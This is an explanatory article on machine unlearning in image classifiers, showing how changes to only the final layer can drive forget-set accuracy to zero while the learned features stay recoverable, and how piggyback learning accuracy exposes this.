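# Why source-task accuracy is a misleading measure of forgetting, and how last-layer changes fool it

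## Features, heads and what accuracy on the old task measures

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses what it learned from some of its training data, without training a new model from scratch. A company might do this because a customer has asked it to delete her photographs. Researchers usually check the result by measuring the changed model's accuracy on examples of what it should have forgotten. There is now good evidence that an image classifier can score near zero on this test without having forgotten, although researchers commonly take such a score to mean that the unlearning worked.

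In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 93.98% of test images right on average. To make it forget one class, they trained it further with random labels on that class's images. Accuracy on that class fell to 0.00%, while accuracy on the other nine was still 92.93%. They then replaced the last layer with a new one and trained only that layer on the full training data, leaving the others frozen. Accuracy on the supposedly forgotten class rose to 92.49%.

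The network was a ResNet-18, one of a family of image classifiers introduced by He, Zhang and colleagues in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Shortcut connections in these networks add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts the eighteen layers as a first convolution, sixteen more in four groups, and a fully connected layer at the end. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. The related dataset CIFAR-100 has 600 images of the same size in each of 100 classes.

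### The two parts of a classifier

A classifier of this kind has the form f(x) = g(h(x)). The feature extractor h consists of all the layers up to the last (some papers say encoder or backbone). It turns an image x into a list of d numbers, the feature vector z = h(x). The head g is the last layer, and it turns the features into one score per class:

score of class k = w_k · z + b_k

Here w_k is a list of d weights for class k, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b_k is a constant. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, a rule known as argmax. Many networks first use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, which doesn't change their order. Some heads have more than one layer. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026)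 uses "head" to mean the last one to three linear layers.

In a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes, the head holds fewer than one in two thousand of the network's parameters. The network produces 512 features per image, so the head has 10 × 512 weights and 10 constants, or 5,130 parameters. The convolutions that He and colleagues list for the 18-layer network have about eleven million weights.

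Accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class has the highest score, regardless of the margin. If one network scores a frog image 6.1 for "frog" and 6.2 for "cat", and another scores it 0.3 for "frog" and 9 for "cat", both count as errors, although the first network's scores clearly contain more evidence for the correct class. The natural baseline is chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes and 1% for a hundred.

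### A whole task, or one class of a task

Engineers often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another. The first stage, pre-training, usually uses a large, general dataset, and its task is called the source task. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on data from a target task, often with a new head because the classes are different. This helps because features learned on the source task carry over to the target task. In a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network pre-trained on 600 images, none of which showed a cat or a truck, reached 76.7% on a new task after fine-tuning on only 30 images. The same kind of network did clearly worse when trained on those 30 images alone.

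In *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning* (2023), Koh, Shon and colleagues studied how to make a network forget its whole source task while keeping its target task. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and then tried to remove its ability to classify CIFAR-100. Such a network has two heads on one feature extractor, g_s for the source task and g_t for the target task. Target predictions never pass through g_s, so anyone can wreck the source head without affecting the target task, a trick they call "last-layer fooling".

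One of their methods reduced source accuracy from 67.46% to 0.02%, which is far below chance. On a test set with equally many images of each of 100 classes, a network whose answers were unrelated to the true classes would still be right about 1% of the time, whichever classes it preferred. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, that is about 100 correct answers, while 0.02% is about two. A network can only be wrong that consistently if its output still depends on the right answer, so this score is evidence that the network still contained information about the source classes.

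In class unlearning, the other main setting, a classifier has to forget one or more whole classes and keep the rest. All the classes share one head, in which each has its own row of weights. Zero accuracy means something different here, because a network that never answers "frog" scores 0% on frogs whatever its features are like, and so does a network that never saw a frog in training. Real forgetting should therefore produce this score, but suppressing a single output is enough to produce it too.

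Some researchers also study the removal of individual examples scattered across all classes, which Jeon and colleagues call random data forgetting. Accuracy on those examples should not fall to zero, because a model that never trained on a particular frog photograph will usually still recognise the frog from training on other frog photographs.

### The usual scorecard

Work on unlearning compares three models. The original model is trained on the full dataset D, which consists of the forget set D_f, the data to be removed, and the retain set D_r, everything else. The retrained model is trained from scratch on D_r alone. The unlearned model is the original after it has been changed by a procedure that takes less compute than retraining. Retraining serves as the reference because a model that never received D_f cannot be influenced by it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and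 colleagues, 2026) calls a deletion exact if it gives the same model that retraining would. It also explains that few people retrain because a full training run for every request is too slow and costly for a large network.

Papers then score the unlearned model on mostly the same few measures. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) includes nearly all of them, and Jeon and colleagues report that recent work often combines them.

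| Measure | Meaning | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | Accuracy on the forget set, or on test images of the forgotten classes | Close to the retrained model; in class unlearning, close to 0% |
| Retain accuracy | Accuracy on the retain set, or on test images of the kept classes | As high as before |
| Test accuracy | Accuracy on images outside the training data | Close to the retrained model |
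| Membership inference | Success of an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data | Close to the retrained model |
| Run time | Time from the original to the unlearned model | Far below that of retraining |

Papers define "unlearning accuracy" differently. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as accuracy on the forget set, while Jeon and colleagues define it as one minus that accuracy, so 100% is a perfect score. The first paper also averages the unlearned model's distances from the retrained model across several measures into a single "average gap".

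Retain accuracy is on the scorecard to catch methods that lower forget accuracy by ruining the classifier. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports an example from class unlearning. The original model had a forget accuracy of 98.65% and a membership inference score of 81.1%. A retrained model had 0.00% and 26.3%, with a retain accuracy of 98.74%. UNSIR, which damages the forgotten class with specially made noise and then repairs the rest, also reduced forget accuracy to 0.00%, but its retain accuracy was 27.55%. The same method kept more than 91% in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gao and colleagues, so the damage depends on how one runs it.

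A membership inference attack that does no better than chance does not by itself prove that unlearning succeeded, as *Learning with Unlearning* points out. Gao and colleagues leave the attack out because they want to know whether a class can be recovered, not whether a given photograph was in the training data. Evaluation therefore relies mostly on forget accuracy. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) treats a low value as a sign that the model has lost what it learned from the deleted examples. By contrast, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses forget accuracy only to verify that the model has stopped predicting the class, and examines the features for the rest of its evaluation.

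### A low score does not say which part changed

Accuracy is a property of the pair (h, g). A correct answer requires both features that separate the classes and a head that maps those features to the right classes, so low accuracy alone does not show whether the features or the head failed.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues contain a direct illustration. Random labels gave a forget accuracy of 0.00% on CIFAR-10. So did NegGrad+, a method that pushes the network's error up on the forget set while training it to stay accurate on the retain set. With a new head on the frozen features, the first network reached 92.49% on the forgotten class and the second 67.09%. The two methods had done quite different things to the features, and forget accuracy was the same to two decimal places. (A retrained model reached 77.35% in the same test without ever having seen the class, which is one reason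 why researchers disagree about what forgetting should mean.)

There is also a general argument, which covers every test that looks only at outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove it by construction. Take a retrained model with features h_r(x) and a head with weights W_r and constants b_r. Widen its last hidden layer so that it also holds the original model's features h_o(x), and give these extra features a weight of zero in the head:

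h̃(x) = (h_r(x), h_o(x))

g̃(z₁, z₂) = W_r z₁ + 0 · z₂ + b_r

The new model has the same outputs as the retrained one on every possible input, so it also has the same forget accuracy and gives the same result under any membership attack that works by querying it. Yet z₂ contains everything the original model had computed about the forgotten class, and a new head could use it. Yong and colleagues prove a closely related result, that a model can match a retrained one on every output over the dataset and still have different features.

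Nobody would build such a model in practice, but the proof shows that no output test can certify that features are absent. It does not show that real unlearning methods leave features in place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out a much simpler, everyday case, in which deleting the forgotten class's output unit reduces forget accuracy to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

### Who wants forgetting, and who can reach the model

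Whether leftover features do any harm depends on why someone wanted the forgetting and on who can get at the model afterwards.

Papers most often give privacy as the reason. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, subject to exceptions. This is one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. In 2025, 764 organisations answered questions from 32 authorities about how they handle erasure requests. The recurring problems the authorities found involved matters such as staff training and back-up copies, not trained models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that erasure requests should also apply to the models.

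A commercial concern motivated Koh and colleagues. A company can pre-train a network on data that only it has, such as Google's private JFT-300M image collection, and anyone who receives the released network can fine-tune it for their own purposes and profit from the company's investment.

Other people want to remove something harmful from a network, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern planted in training images that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited one layer, which reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger was still in the earlier layers and worked again after one to ten training steps.

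Changing the head can be enough to remove an ability for a user who sees only the network's outputs. If a website uses the network to return one label per image, and it never again returns the deleted label, the user can no longer use it to recognize that class, and accuracy measures this loss fairly. Jeon and colleagues call measures of this sort black-box, and those that use a network's weights or features white-box. The accuracies in the table above are black-box measures, as is membership inference in its usual form.

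Someone who holds the weights, by contrast, can discard the head and train a new one. Access to the features alone can be enough. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) describe a face service that deletes a person on request but keeps supplying face features to its customers. A customer who has photographs of that person can train a classifier on the features and recognise them again. Someone with the weights does not always need photographs. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) used only the released model and the identity of the missing class. They generated artificial feature vectors, labelled those the head was least certain about as the forgotten class, and updated the head on them. For several unlearning methods, the model recognised the class again, while its accuracy on the other classes barely changed.

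## How changing only the head drives accuracy to zero

An attacker can sometimes restore a forgotten class by updating only the head. Changing the head to drive a class's accuracy to zero is even easier. The simplest ways to do this need no training or images, take only seconds for anyone who can edit the network's weights, and leave the feature extractor unchanged.

| Change to the head | What disappears | Accuracy afterwards | How to undo it |
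|---|---|---|---|
| Set all weights and constants to zero | The whole task | Chance level | Load a saved head or train a new one |
| Replace them with random numbers | The whole task | Chance level on average | Load a saved head or train a new one |
| Permute the class labels so that none stays in place | The whole task | Close to 0% if the network was accurate | Put the labels back in order |
| Subtract a large number from one class's constant, or set its score to minus infinity | One class | 0% on that class | Add the number back, or stop overriding the score |
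| Reverse the sign of one class's weights | One class | 0% on that class if its features lie close together | Reverse the sign again |

### Disabling a whole head

With all weights and constants at zero, every class gets the same score on every image. The software typically breaks the tie by returning the first class on its list, so accuracy is at chance level, or 1% for 100 classes.

Random weights also give 1% accuracy on average, because every class is equally likely to get the highest score on a given image. A single random draw can do better or worse, because images of one class have similar features and tend to get the same prediction. All the frogs may be classified as trucks or, by luck, as frogs.

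Permuting the labels lowers accuracy even more, although it destroys no information. The network sorts images as well as before but gives each group the wrong name. An image now counts as correct only if the original network mistook it for one particular other class. The network that Koh and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-100 got 32.54% of test images wrong. There are 99 ways to shift all its labels by the same number of places, and each error becomes a correct answer under exactly one of them. Accuracy after such a shift is therefore 32.54/99, or about 0.33%, on average. This is well below the 1% expected by chance, but the change can be reversed by using one typical image per class to work out the new names.

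Zeroing or randomising the head erases its old weights, so anyone without a saved copy has to train a new head. This usually works well if the features are intact. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) reports that training a new head on the frozen feature extractor restores much of the lost performance even after real unlearning methods have changed the features too.

Changing only the source head leaves the scores of a target task with its own head exactly the same, because those scores, W_t h(x) + b_t, depend only on the features h(x) and the target head's weights W_t and constants b_t. Koh and colleagues call collapsing the source classifier a "trivial solution" for this reason. This solution would get an excellent result if source and target accuracy were the only tests.

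### Removing one class from a shared head

Class unlearning takes more care, because wiping the shared head would also ruin predictions for the kept classes. Removing a class requires lowering its score below the others without raising it on images of the kept classes.

The easiest way to do this is to change the constant b_k, which shifts a class's score by the same amount on every image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, call this operation BiasShift and use it to show the weakness of the usual tests. They subtracted 15 from one class's constant in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to 0.00%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. Subtracting 25 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, also reduced accuracy on the target class to 0.00%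 and slightly raised accuracy on the others.

Retain accuracy rises slightly and can't fall, because BiasShift lowers only the forgotten class's score. A kept-class image that the network already classified correctly stays correct. One that it had mistaken for the forgotten class now gets the class with the next highest score, which is sometimes the right one. To bring accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, the subtracted number only has to be larger than that class's biggest lead over the runner-up on any image.

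The same effect is possible without changing any weights. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes in its comparison a method called logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity at prediction time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced forget accuracy from 75.60% to 0.00% and raised retain accuracy from 84.80% to 86.82%. The retrained model's retain accuracy was 85.96%, so the mask did slightly better than retraining by these two measures.

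Anyone who has the weights can easily spot a large shift in a constant. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can also use the unusually low value to identify which class the owner removed. They propose two unlearning methods that keep the constants closer together and spread the change over the head's other weights. However, both methods freeze the feature extractor, so the features of the forgotten class remain as usable as before. Normal-looking constants are therefore not evidence that a network has forgotten anything.

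### A worked example with three classes

Reversing a class's weights is easiest to follow in a tiny network with two features and three classes. Suppose that all images of a class have the same feature vector, the class mean μ, and that the three means have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

μ₁ = (1, 0)

μ₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

μ₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose also that the head has no constants and that its weights equal the means, so w₁ = μ₁, w₂ = μ₂ and w₃ = μ₃. The score of a class is then the cosine of the angle between its weights and the image's features. This score is 1 for the correct class and −0.5 for the other two, so the network is always right.

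Now replace w₁ by −μ₁ = (−1, 0) and leave everything else alone.

| Image from | Original scores (classes 1, 2, 3) | Scores after the flip | Answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −0.5, −0.5 | 2 or 3 (a tie) |
| Class 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 2 |
| Class 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 1 | 3 |

The network never predicts class 1 for these images, and it still classifies every image of classes 2 and 3 correctly, so forget accuracy is 0% and retain accuracy is 100%. But the features haven't moved. A nearest-mean rule ignores the head and picks the class whose mean is closest to the image's features. It still classifies every image correctly, because each image is at distance 0 from its own class's mean and about 1.73 from the others.

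The example also shows why setting the forgotten class's weights to zero isn't enough in a shared head. With w₁ = (0, 0), an image of class 1 gets the scores 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Zero is the highest of these, so the model still predicts class 1, and all three classes keep an accuracy of 100%.

In a real network, features scatter around their means, so a flip can do some harm to the kept classes. A feature vector that points directly away from μ₁ now gets a score of 1 for class 1 and only 0.5 for the other two. Class 1 has the highest score for every direction within 30 degrees of this vector. This wedge lies between the means of classes 2 and 3, so the network would label some of their less typical images as class 1. The kept classes' lead over class 1 also shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 at their means. A training procedure can repair some of this by adjusting the other weights too.

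### Neural collapse, and why gradient ascent flips the weights

The three-class network is a small case of neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears late in training, when a classifier makes almost no errors on its training data any more. Gao and colleagues list four properties:

- **The features of each class gather at one point**, the class mean.
- **The class means are spread out evenly.** Measured from their common centre, they have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. For K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for a hundred. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.
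- **The head lines up with the features**, so that each class's weights point in the same direction as its mean.
- **The head gives the same answers as the nearest-mean rule.**

Trained networks don't reach this ideal, but they can come very close. For the original CIFAR-10 network of Gao and colleagues, the nearest-mean rule had an average test accuracy of 94.00% and the head had 93.98%.

To measure how unlearning affects the third property, they scale a class's weights and its centred mean to length one and take the distance between them. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the three-class example, the flip raises it from 0 to 2 for class 1 and leaves it at 0 for the others. In real networks, they find that the distance after unlearning is clearly larger for the forgotten class and changes little for the kept ones. They call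 this feature-classifier misalignment.

Their Proposition 1 explains how gradient ascent on the forget class can cause it. The proposition assumes that the original network has fully collapsed, that its head has no constants, and that the class means stay fixed during unlearning. Training then minimises

retain loss − forget loss + weight decay

where weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the head's weights. If class k is the one to forget, the resulting weights are

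w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k

w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_k for each kept class i

with α, β and γ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weights now point away from its mean, as in the three-class example. The kept classes' weights have gained a component along the forgotten mean, which raises their scores on the forgotten images.

The proof looks for a point where the gradient is zero. With fixed features, only the head can change, and each class contributes a single feature vector. Let p be the probability that the network gives class k at its own mean, and q the probability that it gives class k at the mean of a kept class. A symmetry argument shows that q is the same for all kept classes. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the gradient for w_k is zero when

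λ w_k = −μ_k + p μ_k − (q / (K − 1)) × (sum of the other means)

In a collapsed network the centred means add up to zero, so the sum of the other means is −μ_k. The right-hand side then reduces to a multiple of μ_k:

λ w_k = −(1 − p − q / (K − 1)) μ_k

When the network gives class k a low probability, the bracket is positive and the weights point away from the mean. Without weight decay, the objective would have no minimum, because one could keep lowering it by making the flipped weights longer.

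By Corollary 1, forget accuracy on the training images is then zero. Here Gao and colleagues predict the class whose weights make the smallest angle with the features, so the weights' lengths don't matter. The weights of the forgotten class k are at 180 degrees to its mean, the largest possible angle. Every other class has a smaller angle, so the prediction is never class k.

The most doubtful assumption is that the features stay fixed. When the same researchers let NegGrad+ change all layers of a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-mean rule's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.99% to 52.00%, so the features did change considerably. The symmetry argument has a smaller gap, because it relies on a lemma about lists of scores whose squares add up to at most one, and trained networks often produce much larger scores. In that case, a solution that assigns most of the forgotten images to one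 kept class can have a lower loss than the symmetric one. The forgotten class's weights would still point broadly away from its mean, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on symmetry.

### Equal outputs, different features

A flipped or shifted head produces different outputs from a retrained model, so a careful comparison of all the scores might distinguish the two. But Theorem 1 of Yong and colleagues, which concerns models with equal outputs but different features, shows that we can't rely on such a comparison.

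Their proof uses directions in feature space that have no effect on the scores. Take a retrained model with features h_r(x) and a head with weights W. If W has 10 rows and 512 columns, there are at least 502 independent directions n for which W n = 0. Pick one, add it to the features of every image in the forget set, and leave the retain set alone. The scores on the forget set are

W (h_r(x) + n) + b = W h_r(x) + b

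which are the retrained model's scores. In the three-class example, one could add a third feature that equals 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for all others, and give it a weight of zero in the head. The outputs would stay the same, but a new head could use the third feature to pick out the forget set perfectly. Yong and colleagues prove this as well: some linear function of the features has different values in the two models.

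This construction needs no additional features, unlike the widened network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, because an ordinary network already has plenty of directions that don't affect its head's output. Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest, and it is only an existence proof. Different features are also weak evidence of leftover knowledge by themselves, since two networks retrained from different random starting weights have different features.

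### Why no change to the head can remove information from the features

The general reason comes from information theory. The mutual information I(Y; Z) between an image's class Y and its features Z is the number of bits that the features reveal about the class. It depends on the images, their labels and the feature extractor. The head takes the features as input, so changing the head does not change I(Y; Z).

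The head does affect I(Y; S), the information in the scores. A standard result called the data-processing inequality says that

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; Z)

because the head computes the scores from the features alone and can't add information about the class. It can discard some, but a new head can start again from Z and use all of it.

In the three-class example with equally common classes, the features hold log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the class with certainty. Setting the whole head to zero reduces the information in the scores to 0 bits. After the flip, the scores still hold all 1.58 bits, because the combination −1, −0.5, −0.5 occurs only for class 1. A user who sees only the final answer gets about 0.92 bits if ties go to class 2, since classes 1 and 2 then look the same. The features hold 1.58 bits in all of these cases. (Measuring mutual information in a real network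 is much harder, because one has to estimate it from a limited number of images.)

In a collapsed network, a class's weights point along its mean, so erasing them does remove a rough copy of what the class's features look like. If the row was only flipped, someone who has the network can recover that direction by reversing the sign, without any images. If the owner overwrote the row with random numbers instead, an attacker would need images or some other way to find the class in feature space.

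### Why training finds the same shortcut

Ordinary training tends towards these tricks even when nobody intends them. Methods such as random labels and gradient ascent compute their loss from the model's outputs, so any change that produces the desired outputs lowers the loss, whether it happens in the head or in the features.

The head is the shortest way to change the outputs. For an image with features z, the gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss are

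gradient for w_k = (p_k − y_k) z

gradient for b_k = p_k − y_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives class k, and y_k is 1 if k is the image's label and 0 otherwise. Suppose that someone trains the three-class network on one image of class 1 with the false label "2". Softmax turns the original scores into probabilities of about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. One gradient step on the head with a learning rate of 1 subtracts 0.69 μ₁ from w₁, adds 0.85 μ₁ to w₂ and subtracts 0.15 μ₁ from w₃. The scores for class 1 images are now 0.31, 0.35 and −0.65, so the network calls them class 2. It still classifies classes 2 and 3 correctly. A single step on a single image has reduced forget accuracy from 100% to zero without moving any features. A smaller learning rate would need more steps, but in a collapsed network all images of the class push its weights in the same direction.

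Changing the features is slower than changing the head. The gradient has to pass back through the head and many earlier layers, and the kept classes depend on those layers too. A change that scrambles the forgotten class's features may also damage the others, which raises the retain loss and produces a gradient that opposes the change. Once the head has brought the outputs close to what the loss asks for, little gradient remains to change the features.

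Gao and colleagues saw this order of events when they used random labels to make a CIFAR-10 network forget airplanes. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while new linear heads and the nearest-mean rule kept high accuracy on airplanes throughout. They also found that most of the methods they tested reach similar forget and retain accuracy when only the head can change.

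Even training that never uses the forget set pushes the head in this direction. Zheng and colleagues note that if class c is missing from the data, y_c is always 0, so the gradient for its constant is always p_c, which is positive. Every step of plain gradient descent therefore lowers b_c. The gradient for the class's weights has no fixed sign, because it also depends on the features. b_c falls more slowly as p_c approaches zero, and optimisers and weight decay can alter the details, but the tendency is clear in their experiments. After they removed three classes from CIFAR-10, both fine-tuning and retraining from scratch gave these classes much lower constants than the rest.

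A low constant therefore doesn't prove that the accuracy measure was fooled, since a retrained model has one too. Hatami and colleagues make the same point, and they also judge methods by the features. When used to make a five-layer network forget cats, several existing methods made the constant for "cat" strongly negative. In similar tests, much of the forgotten class's structure remained in the deeper layers.

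In large-scale tests, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that leading methods either ruined the quality of the features or merely modified the classifier, leaving the features similar to the original model's.

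## Disposable transfer learning and piggyback learning accuracy

The term "last-layer fooling" comes from research that Koh and colleagues presented at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2023. They asked how a company can release a network without also giving away the expensive training behind it.

Fine-tuning on few images changes the weights only a little, so customers who receive the fine-tuned network also get most of what it learned from the company's private data.

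Experiments by Koh and colleagues suggest that reusing an adapted network for another task, which they call piggyback learning, improves accuracy considerably. They adapted their CIFAR-100 network to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images), then fine-tuned it on 10% of the training images of STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. It reached 65.25% accuracy, while a network trained from random weights on the same STL-10 images reached 39.58%.

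To prevent this, they propose "disposable transfer learning", which adds a third stage before release. In this stage, the owner, who still has all the source data, tries to remove the source task while keeping the target task.

### The combined loss

The third stage minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) L_retain + λ L_unlearn

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on forgetting.

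L_retain uses distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Here the network has to reproduce its own target outputs from just before disposal:

L_retain = average over source images x of KL( P(y | x; θ_tl) ‖ P(y | x; θ) )

θ_tl stands for the old weights and θ for the current ones. The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Oddly, the images come from the source task. The old network might give a CIFAR-100 photograph of a wolf a probability of 70% for "dog" and 20% for "deer", and the new one then has to do the same. Koh and colleagues chose source images because 500 target images are too few to represent the target task, while CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. In their comparison, distillation kept more target accuracy than ordinary training on the target labels did, for the same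 amount of forgetting.

For L_unlearn they tried three simple losses from earlier work:

- **Random labels.** The network trains on source images with randomly chosen labels.
- **Uniform outputs.** The network trains to give every source class the same probability, which is 1% for CIFAR-100.
- **Negated cross-entropy.** The network trains to give the correct class as low a probability as possible. This is gradient ascent on the usual loss.

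All three specify only what the source head should output. The supplement to *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* explains why this is a particular weakness of negated cross-entropy. That loss goes to minus infinity as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Changing a few neurons in the top layers is enough to make this happen, so training can minimize the loss with little change to the rest of the feature extractor.

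### Gradient collision

Koh and colleagues designed a fourth loss to make the source task hard to learn again. It relies on a standard approximation of how a training step on one image affects the loss on another.

Write ℓ_m and ℓ_n for the losses on images m and n. A gradient descent step on image m with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇ℓ_m

For a small step, the loss on image n changes by approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

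Δℓ_n ≈ ∇ℓ_n · Δθ = −η ∇ℓ_m · ∇ℓ_n

So the inner product of the two gradients determines whether learning one image helps with the other. Suppose a network has only two weights, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and η is 0.01. The inner product is 3, so a step on the first image lowers the loss on the second by about 0.03. If the second gradient were (−1, 1), the inner product would be −1 and the same step would raise the loss by about 0.01. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the same approximation to predict whether a training step on the retain set will undo the forgetting in ordinary unlearning.

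The gradient collision loss is the average of this inner product over all pairs of source images. Minimising it pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular or even opposite, so learning from one source image no longer helps with the others.

CIFAR-100 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, too many to compute. The method therefore splits each training batch into four chunks, averages the gradients within each chunk and uses the six pairs of chunks. Minimising a function of gradients requires second derivatives, but Koh and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of chunks instead of quadratically.

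Changes to the last layer can still fool the new loss. Gradients reach the feature extractor through the head's weights, so if those weights are all zero, the feature extractor's gradients and their inner products are zero too. A zeroed head isn't necessarily the best solution, because the loss can fall below zero, but we would need an experiment to find out how much the features change.

### How piggyback learning accuracy works

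Koh and colleagues needed a way to compare the four losses. They rejected source accuracy as a "less effective measure due to trivial solutions such as last-layer fooling". Their replacement, piggyback learning accuracy, copies what a free rider would do:

1. Take the network after disposal.
2. Fine-tune it on the training images of some further task.
3. Measure its accuracy on that task's test images.

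Low piggyback learning accuracy is good for the owner. When the further task is part of the source data, the accuracy indicates how well the source task can be recovered, and when the task is new, it indicates how useful the network still is as a starting point for other work.

If the owner damages only the source-task head, piggyback learning accuracy doesn't fall at all, because the free rider trains a new head anyway. The measure therefore shows when source-task accuracy has dropped only because the last layer changed.

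### What happened to the source task

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 as the source task and 1% of CIFAR-10 as the target task. For a fair comparison, Koh and colleagues chose λ separately for each loss so that target accuracy was similar. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last three columns are piggyback accuracies after fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-100, 10% of STL-10, and 1% of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits.

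| Network | Source | Target | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disposal | 67.46 | 70.93 | 68.10 | 65.25 | 61.97 |
| Random labels | 1.64 | 69.00 | 53.94 | 62.25 | 65.98 |
| Uniform outputs | 2.74 | 71.41 | 55.06 | 64.08 | 69.63 |
| Negated cross-entropy | 0.02 | 71.17 | 60.92 | 65.16 | 71.10 |
| Gradient collision | 2.41 | 68.96 | 43.57 | 57.78 | 55.87 |
| Trained on target data only | 1.22 | 35.12 | 27.67 | 41.90 | 31.33 |
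| Untrained | 1.00 | 8.53 | 25.75 | 39.58 | 22.40 |

By source accuracy, all four losses look successful, and gradient collision looks worse than two of the others. But after fine-tuning on a tenth of the source data, the four networks recover to between 43.57% and 60.92%, and the gradient collision network has the lowest accuracy by more than ten points. The networks trained with uniform outputs and gradient collision had almost the same source accuracy, 2.74% and 2.41%, but their piggyback accuracies differ by 11.49 points.

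The supplement also compares the two measures over many values of λ. Their rank correlation was −0.505, so networks with lower source accuracy tended to recover *better*. This may not hold in general, because nearly all the source accuracies were below 2.5% and the points came from only four losses. But it's fairly strong evidence that differences between very low source accuracies are a poor measure of forgetting.

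### A score below chance

The network trained with negated cross-entropy had a source accuracy of 0.02%, far below chance, yet it recovered best of the four. It must still have some information about the right answers to be wrong so reliably.

The network doesn't have to recognise all 100 classes to score this badly, though. If it could only tell animals from everything else, it could still get 0% accuracy by answering "truck" for every animal and "wolf" for every other image. The recovery to 60.92% is therefore much better evidence that a lot of information about the source classes remains.

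How far below chance a network scores is also a poor guide to how well it will recover. When Koh and colleagues used 10% of STL-10 as the target task, negated cross-entropy again had a source accuracy of 0.02% and recovered best, to 57.75%. But in a third experiment, with Tiny-ImageNet as the source task and 10% of CIFAR-100 as the target task, the order changed. Guessing gives 0.5% on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. After fine-tuning on 6% of the source data, the results were:

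| Network | Source accuracy (%) | Piggyback accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before disposal | 38.06 | 39.12 |
| Random labels | 1.22 | 29.20 |
| Uniform outputs | 5.66 | 28.00 |
| Negated cross-entropy | 0.06 | 27.20 |
| Gradient collision | 5.46 | 26.40 |
| Trained on target data only | 0.41 | 17.16 |

In this experiment, models trained to forget with negated cross-entropy recovered less accuracy than those trained with random labels or uniform outputs, despite a score far below chance. Gradient collision, the loss Koh and colleagues propose, was ahead by only 0.8 points, and they give no error bars for these accuracies, so the experiment is weak evidence that their loss is better.

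### How much of the head start remains

Koh and colleagues mostly compare piggyback accuracy with its value before disposal. Comparing it with the accuracy of a network never trained on the source data is at least as important. The supplement has two such controls, an untrained network and one trained from scratch on the target data only, and recommends the second for judging the unlearned models.

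With these numbers one can work out how much of the advantage from pre-training survives disposal:

(piggyback accuracy − accuracy of the target-only network) / (accuracy before disposal − accuracy of the target-only network)

For gradient collision on CIFAR-100, this is (43.57 − 27.67) / (68.10 − 27.67), or 39%. The same calculation for the rest of the main experiment gives:

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
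|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 65% | 87% | 113% |
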